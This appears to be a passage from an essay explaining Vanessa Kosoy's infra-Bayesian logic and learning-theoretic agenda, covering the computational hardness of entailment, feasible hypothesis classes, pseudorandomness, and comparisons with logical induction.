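The objection applies better to infra-Bayesian logic, in which each sentence stands for a convex set of distributions. An agent that writes its hypotheses in this language needs to know which sentences follow from which. Kosoy's best guess is that this problem, in the full version of the logic, is *co-RE*, meaning that a program could eventually detect every case in which one sentence does not follow from another, but might run forever when it does. By contrast, proof search in ordinary first-order logic eventually finds a proof of everything that follows, but may never stop when there is none. If her guess is right and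 the problem is no easier than that, an agent could refute false entailments but would have no method guaranteed to confirm every true one.

Even in ordinary propositional logic, checking whether a list of sentences is consistent is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Kosoy conjectures that an efficient method does exist for a much simpler fragment of her logic, one without quantifiers in which each sentence stands for a set defined only by equations. In the interview she said that they had not proved anything about this but that there was some hope.

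Her evidence is an algorithm for a related logic in which sentences stand for subspaces, such as lines and planes through a point. The algorithm gives every sentence a number from 0 to 1, which represents its subspace's share of the dimensions of the whole space. If one sentence entails another, its number can't be larger than the other's. For any two sentences, the numbers for "both" and "either" must add up to the same total as the numbers for the sentences themselves. A computer can quickly check whether any numbers meet these conditions. Consistent sentences always have such numbers, but Kosoy has not fully proved that sentences with such numbers are always consistent.

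Suppose that any two of three sentences contradict each other and together cover every possibility. In ordinary logic this is inconsistent, because exactly one sentence in each pair would have to be true, but two of the three must share a truth value. The algorithm gives each sentence the number 1/2 and accepts these assumptions. In the logic of subspaces that is correct, because any two of three different lines through a point in a plane meet only at that point and together span the plane.

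This logic is faster because it drops the requirement that each sentence be either true or false, which causes much of the difficulty of ordinary logic. It may be useful for describing environments, but it would be little help to somebody who wants to know whether a particular digit is a 7.

### Hypotheses that are both rich and feasible

The abstract theory of infra-Bayesianism leaves out computing time, but so does the abstract theory of Bayesian inference. Kosoy's research plan, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which uses Solomonoff's prior and can't be run on any computer. She treats limited computing power as an unsolved problem for any theory of agents.

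She notes that an obvious remedy, considering only short programs that finish within a fixed time limit, usually gives agents that a computer could run in principle but not in practice. She connects the difficulty with *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. For example, suppose a short, fast encryption program produces a stream of bits from a secret 256-bit key. After a few hundred bits, probably only one key fits, so a Bayesian with unlimited time could predict the rest. But if the encryption is secure, no efficient learner can do noticeably better than guessing. So no efficient method, whether it uses sharp probabilities or sets of them, can learn a class that contains this program with every possible key.

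At the other extreme, efficient algorithms can learn worlds with a small number of states, provided the worlds contain no traps. But a world of 100 objects with ten possible states each has 10^100 states. Kosoy wants a class of hypotheses between these extremes that is rich enough to describe the real world and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. Finding good plans should be feasible, and an efficient learner should have low regret if there are no traps. One candidate is a language that builds large worlds out of parts that don't interact and processes on different timescales. An agent can find the best plan for such a world in time polynomial in the length of its description, but there are no regret bounds yet.

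For beliefs about programs, she suggests starting with *finite automata*, machines with a fixed number of internal states. A machine with seven states can read a number digit by digit and determine whether it is divisible by 7. Known algorithms can identify such a machine efficiently if they can run it on inputs they choose and receive a counterexample whenever they guess wrong. An agent can get the counterexamples by predicting outputs and noticing its mistakes, and the number of mistakes grows only as a power of the number of states.

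A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* questioned whether a learner needs to be able to calculate what its hypotheses predict. For example, a learner might have two hypotheses about a box that takes a network of points and returns a number. Under the first, the number is the size of the largest group in which every two points are connected. Under the second, it is the size of the largest group in which no two are. Both numbers are hard to calculate for large networks. But if the learner gives the box ten points that are all connected to each other, the box returns 10 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, so a single test shows which is right.

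The reply was that such cases are rare outside contrived examples, and that it is extremely implausible that anyone could write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and contains an exact description of the universe. The example also shows the difference between learning a rule and using it. After the test, the learner knows what the box does but still can't predict its answer for a large new network, and that remaining ignorance is logical uncertainty.

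### Digits that no cheap method can predict

Another complaint about logical induction is that it treats a good enough pseudorandom sequence as random. Kosoy answered that this problem is not specific to logical induction. By definition, no efficient algorithm can tell a pseudorandom sequence from a random one, and neither can an infra-Bayesian agent with limited computing time. If the far digits of π are pseudorandom, replacing a single probability of 10% with an interval will not reveal any pattern in them.

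This limit can also help an agent. The hypothesis that each digit of π has an independent 10% chance of being a 7 is false, because a calculation fixes every digit. But suppose an efficient agent uses this hypothesis to bet against an equally limited bookmaker, and would earn about 50 dollars if the digits were random. If it earned much less on the real digits, we could tell them from random ones by running the agent and counting its winnings. No efficient test can do that, so the agent must earn about 50 dollars on the real digits too, and the false hypothesis does it no harm against this bookmaker.

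The argument is informal, and it fails if the bookmaker has already calculated the digits. He can then offer only bets that the agent will lose, as Omega did with Bob. An agent whose set leaves each digit open refuses those bets, but it also refuses the profitable bets that the limited bookmaker offers.

### The same test for logical induction

A logical inductor also has two tasks, weighting its traders and finding prices. It has one clear advantage, because Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can do both. Nobody has to judge which traders are right, because the program lists every efficient one.

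However, the order of the list matters a great deal. The trading firm gives the 1,000th trader a weight of at most $2^{-1001}$. The firm as a whole gains less than one dollar and the other traders lose at most two, so this trader's share of the firm can gain up to three dollars. The trader could therefore win up to $3\times2^{1001}$ dollars, or about 10^302, before the guarantee forces the prices to change. Moving it to the top of the list would reduce that maximum to 12 dollars. The choice of list can matter as much here as the choice of sets does for an infra-Bayesian, although it does not affect the limit that the prices of theorems approach.

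Logical induction must also solve a general fixed-point problem each day, which its algorithm does by brute force. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that waiting for a fixed sequence of theorems is bound to be astronomically inefficient, and that a logical inductor does not use what it has learned to improve how it learns. Kosoy allows that logical induction may prove useful within her proposal for agents that experiment on a computer.

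Her convex gamblers might make the daily search for prices easier. A trader that compares the price $p_1$ of φ with the price $p_2$ of "not not φ" can demand $p_2-p_1$ shares of the first and $p_1-p_2$ of the second. These demands are the negative gradient of $\tfrac12(p_1-p_2)^2$, which is convex, so the trader is a convex gambler. So is a trader that buys a share below some fixed price and sells it above that price. A market open only to convex gamblers could need much less computation, but its guarantees would not cover the traders it excluded.
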